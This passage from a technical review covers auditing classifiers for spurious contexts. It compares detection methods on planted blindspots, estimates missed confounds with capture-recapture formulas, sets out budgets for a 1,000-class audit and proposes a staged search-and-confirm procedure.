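| ICON | All suspected contexts, with labels | Not measured (22% to 34% of importance misassigned in hidden layers) | Few in tests with known answers | About 250 labeled images |
| Edits to activations | The context, usually with a probe for it | Not measured | Directions that mix concept and context, unnatural activations | Labeled examples, separate validation probes, access to the network |
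| Sparse autoencoder | Nothing | Not measured | Latents that mix separate features | A second network to train, thousands of latents to read |
| Clustering of mistakes | The right label for each test image | 88% of planted blindspots in drawings, 48% in photographs | 2% of reports in drawings, not measured in photographs | A labeled test set, about ten groups to read |
| Failure conditions proposed by a language model | The task | 90% of 21 failure patterns | 26% of reports | Language-model calls, 102 reports to read |
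| Text patterns written as code | The labels | 6 of 8 identity attributes | None confirmed in 13 tests on film reviews | 5,000 examples, language-model calls, two graphics processors |
| Comparison of top-ranked images | A query | Not measured (AUC of 0.93 for predicting the ranking) | Legitimate associations | Captions for up to 2,000 images per query |
| AI agent that makes test images | The class | Both of two planted dependencies in 5 of 10 models | Not measured | Up to about $3 per class |

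Recall figures exist only where researchers planted the faults or wrote the list themselves. The 90% figure comes from Zhang and colleagues' list of object-detection failures, many of which have nothing to do with context. The six-of-eight figure comes from Ravuru and Srivastava, whose text method searched for patterns in comments labeled as toxic or harmless. Six of the ten patterns it found contained words for identities that annotators had marked in the data, such as "Muslim" or "black". Together, these six patterns covered all eight listed identities except male and female. The eight identities are a convenient reference list, but nobody has shown that each one is a confound in those classifiers or that the list is complete.

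For methods that start from a named context, confound recall depends mainly on who wrote the list of contexts. The budget below estimates how often a test with counterfactual pairs would detect a listed context that matters.

### Comparisons on the same models

Plumb and colleagues ran four methods on the same 100 networks, each trained to detect whether an image of computer-drawn shapes contained a square. To create a blindspot, the researchers chose a combination of features, such as a square with a blue circle, and mislabeled the training images that showed it. The networks then got nearly every such image wrong and nearly every other image right, so the researchers had a complete list of the blindspots, with one to three per network. They repeated the experiment with photographs from COCO, using looser thresholds of 50%.

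| Method | Blindspots found, drawings | False reports, drawings | Blindspots found, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |

Every method found far fewer blindspots in photographs than in artificial images, even though the looser thresholds made success easier. Spotlight and Domino also swapped places in the ranking, partly because Domino represents images with CLIP, which suits photographs better than drawings. A ranking from artificial images may therefore not hold for a real audit. The false-report rates are probably too low because they exclude every network in which a method found nothing. There is no such rate for photographs because those networks may also have had blindspots that nobody planted.

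All four methods found a smaller share of a network's blindspots when it had more of them, often because they merged several into one group. This matters for a large classifier, which may have learned hundreds of contexts. PlaneSpot is also the researchers' own method. In addition, mislabeled training images produce a much cleaner fault than ordinary context does.

Other comparisons stay within one family of methods:

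- **Generated images.** Casper and colleagues found that different tools succeeded on different triggers, in ways that were hard to predict.
- **Agents.** Li and colleagues compared their agent with a similar one that did not check its own conclusions. On the ten models with two planted dependencies, the simpler agent never found both.
- **Text.** Ravuru and Srivastava also ranked single words by how strongly they went with the toxic label. The top ten were all insults, and none named any of the eight identities.
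- **Labeled concepts.** In *ICON decomposition*, the auditor's list grew from 5 concepts to 100. ICON's error in the last hidden layer stayed near 0.20, while the seven other methods ended between 0.40 and 0.85.
- **Top-ranked images.** The method of Parent and colleagues did best with 16 items per query. With only two, it predicted the ranking of jewelry photographs slightly worse than Domino did (an AUC of 0.56 against 0.61).

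Comparing different families of methods on the same network, such as visual screening and clustering of mistakes, would be more useful to an auditor who has to choose between them. That would need a network with many known confounds of ordinary strength, which none of these studies provides.

### Estimating recall without an answer key

Two independent audits of the same model can give a rough estimate of how many confounds both missed. Biologists use the same idea, called capture-recapture, to estimate fish populations. They mark the fish in one catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked.

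Let N be the unknown number of confounds. The first audit finds a of them, the second finds b, and m appear in both. If the second audit finds the same share of the first audit's confounds as of all confounds, then m/a = b/N, and so

N ≈ ab/m

Suppose one audit of a model finds 30 confounds, another finds 24, and 12 of these appear in both. The estimated total is 30 × 24 / 12 = 60. Together the audits have found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 different confounds, so about 18 remain undetected. Estimated recall is 50% for the first audit, 40% for the second and 70% for the two together.

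The formula fails when the audits have nothing in common, because m is then zero. *Context Engineering* (2026), a guide to structured work with AI systems, uses Chapman's correction:

N ≈ (a + 1)(b + 1)/(m + 1) − 1

For the invented audits this gives 59, with a standard error of about 8. The true total could easily be anywhere from 42, if the audits found everything, to about 75. The correction avoids dividing by zero, but it doesn't make up for missing evidence. In the guide's example, one reviewer found no defects and another found 12, and the formula gives a total of 12, even though the first reviewer's result provides no information about what the second one missed.

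Software engineers have used such estimates to decide when to stop inspecting. According to *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014), suitable estimates need at least four inspectors. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) describes what two inspectors must record: the defects found only by the first, only by the second, and by both. The last count is harder when auditing a neural network, because the same confound may appear as "hands" in one report and "fingers" in another. Counting these as two confounds makes m too small and the estimated total too large. False reports also inflate a and b, so the auditor should confirm each confound before counting it.

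### Why shared blind spots make recall look high

The two audits are rarely independent. Suppose the model in the example really has 100 confounds, and neither method can detect 40 of them, such as differences in staining or camera settings. Of the other 60, the first audit finds 30 and the second independently finds 24, with 12 found by both. These are the same counts as before, so the estimated total is again 60. The auditor would report a combined recall of 70% (42 of 60), but the true recall is 42% (42 of 100).

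More generally, let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of all confounds that each audit finds, and p₁₂ the share that both find. Then a ≈ Np₁, b ≈ Np₂ and m ≈ Np₁₂, so

ab/m ≈ N × p₁p₂/p₁₂

If the two audits are independent, the share of confounds that both find, p₁₂, equals p₁p₂, and the estimated total is correct. If confounds that are easy for one method to find are also easy for the other, p₁₂ is larger and the estimate is too low. In the example, p₁ = 0.30, p₂ = 0.24 and p₁₂ = 0.12, so the estimate is 60% of the true total. If the methods specialize in different confounds, with one finding mostly objects and the other mostly textures, their findings overlap little and the estimate is too high.

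Repeated audits by AI models give some idea of how overlap varies. *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026) covers 24 audits of Rust software, which found 51 different defects that were not yet public. Fifteen of these appeared in only one audit, so a single audit would have given a poor picture of the total. Three audits by one model without guidance had none of these defects in common. With full guidance, three audits by the same model found 25 defects, and all three found 10 of them. The overlap may have increased partly because the guided audits were better. But shared instructions also direct auditors to the same places, and we can't separate the two effects using these counts. The same problem arises when two confound searches both rely on CLIP or on the same language model's guesses.

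### Do the two ImageNet audits allow an estimate?

The two visual audits of ImageNet seem well suited to a capture-recapture estimate. The single-neuron audit flagged 357 classes, including 54 of the 100 in Spurious ImageNet, which came from the other audit. If the single-neuron audit found 54% of all affected classes, the total would be 357 / 0.54, or about 660 of the 1,000 classes.

This figure means very little. Neuhaus and colleagues warn that the audits may have flagged the same class for different features. The neuron audit flagged 36% of all ImageNet classes, so it would match about 36 of the 100 by chance. The audits also used different networks and different definitions of a spurious feature. Both relied on robust networks and on people looking at pictures, so they probably miss some of the same features.

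Neuhaus and colleagues took a step towards a fair comparison by applying their method to the other audit's network, where it found more varied groups of photographs and more spurious features than the single-neuron method did. To turn this into an estimate, someone would have to confirm the features from both methods by the same standard and match them one by one. The estimate would still omit any features that neither method can show.

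### A budget for 1,000 classes

Suppose a company wants to audit a classifier with 1,000 classes. A visual screen takes one person about 13 hours. Alternatively, the company could guess ten contexts for each class and test them all with edited or generated images. Even at 20 images per context, 10 with the context and 10 without, this requires 200,000 images. If a person spends five seconds checking that each image shows what it should, that takes 278 hours, or about seven working weeks.

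The table includes the cost of the images at 8 cents each, the price Yang and colleagues paid for SpuriVerse. It leaves out the network's computing time.

| Plan | Images to check | Human time | Cost of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual screen only | None | 13 hours | None |
| Ten guesses per class, 20 images each | 200,000 | 278 hours | $16,000 |
| Ten guesses per class, 100 images each | 1,000,000 | 1,389 hours | $80,000 |
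| Visual screen, then 100 images for each of 322 candidates | 32,200 | 58 hours | $2,576 |

The screen takes somewhat more work than it appears to. Its 128,000 pictures took 200 optimization steps each, or 25.6 million steps in all, and it needs a robust network trained on similar data. Other searches also involve work that is easy to overlook. Captioning 2,000 images for each class would produce two million captions and take 23 days at one caption per second.

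Twenty images per context are also too few for a reliable test. SpuriVerse's threshold of a 30-point drop would flag a context that truly lowers accuracy from 90% to 60% only 61% of the time. It would also flag harmless contexts by chance, 3% of the time when accuracy is 90% and 13% when it is 50%, so testing 10,000 mostly harmless candidate contexts would produce between 300 and 1,300 false alarms.

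With 50 images of each kind, the auditor can lower the threshold to 20 points. The test would then detect the same real effect about 90% of the time, and a harmless context would exceed the threshold less than 3% of the time in either case. The larger test costs five times as much per context, so it makes sense only after a search has shortened the list of contexts.

These tests compare images with and without the context when the label should stay the same. Checking separately whether the model predicts the class from the context alone, and whether it misses the object when the context is absent, takes twice as many images because the object and the context must each be shown with and without the other, and both must also be left out.

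### A staged procedure

These costs suggest using a cheap method to search widely and a more expensive one to check the results:

1. **Decide which contexts the model may use.** The answer depends on what the model is for.
2. **Search widely with at least two unlike methods.** A visual screen and a clustering of the model's mistakes would be a reasonable pair. Records of where the images came from can cover contexts that have no name. At this stage, a missed confound is worse than a false alarm.
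3. **Confirm each candidate with new images.** The auditor should use images that played no part in the search, with and without the context and the object.
4. **Edit the activations where the cause matters.** A developer may need to know whether the fault is in the last layer, which is cheap to retrain, or in the features below it.
5. **Search again after any repair.** Plumb and colleagues cite evidence that fixing one blindspot often makes others worse.

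The visual screen in step 2 tends to find contexts that trigger a class on their own, so it needs to be used with another method. It would probably miss the fault in a model that recognizes violins only when someone is playing them. Clustering could find that fault if the test set includes enough images of violins on tables.

Ravuru and Srivastava used a similar sequence for text. On MultiNLI, a language model proposed 625 patterns, and removing faulty code and duplicates left 172. Statistical tests and a limit of ten then narrowed these to ten candidates for the counterfactual test. The limit saves money, but patterns below the top ten go untested even if the model relies on them. Among the ten, the pattern most strongly linked to a label, with ten times the usual odds, failed confirmation for both models, so ranking candidates by correlation alone would have put a false alarm at the top.

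Human judgments also need confirmation. Of the features that people accepted for SpuriVerse, 36% failed the test with generated images, though some of these may have been real effects that the test missed because it used so few images.

Edits to activations come late because their results are the hardest to interpret. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe three common problems in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*. An edit may affect several behaviors at once, it may work on one input and fail on a similar one, and several features may seem to cause the same behavior. These problems don't invalidate a result from step 3. If removing the hands from photographs lowers the violin score, the model has a fault even if the auditor can't locate it in the activations.

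### How the stages combine

A confound reaches the final report only if it gets through every stage that can reject it, so the recalls multiply. If the search finds 60% of the confounds, and confirmation keeps 90% of those, then

total recall = 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54

Out of 100 confounds, the search finds 60 and confirmation keeps 54 of those. Suppose the search also reports 140 false candidates and confirmation lets 5% of them, or 7, through. Confirmation then raises precision from 30% (60 of 200 candidates) to 89% (54 of 61).

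The second figure in the product must be the recall among confounds the search already found. These may be stronger than average and easier to confirm, so a confirmation rate measured on all confounds could be too low.

The calculation also shows where extra money would help most. A perfect confirmation test would raise total recall only from 54% to 60%. A second search that also finds 60% of the confounds, independently of the first, would bring the share found by at least one to

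1 − (1 − 0.6)(1 − 0.6) = 0.84

and total recall to 0.84 × 0.9, or 76%. If the second search finds exactly the same confounds as the first, it adds nothing. A weaker search that looks for different things can therefore be a better purchase than a stronger version of the first one.

The same arithmetic is a reason not to use step 4 as another filter. If activation edits reproduced 80% of real confounds and the auditor discarded the rest, total recall with a single search would fall from 54% to 43%.
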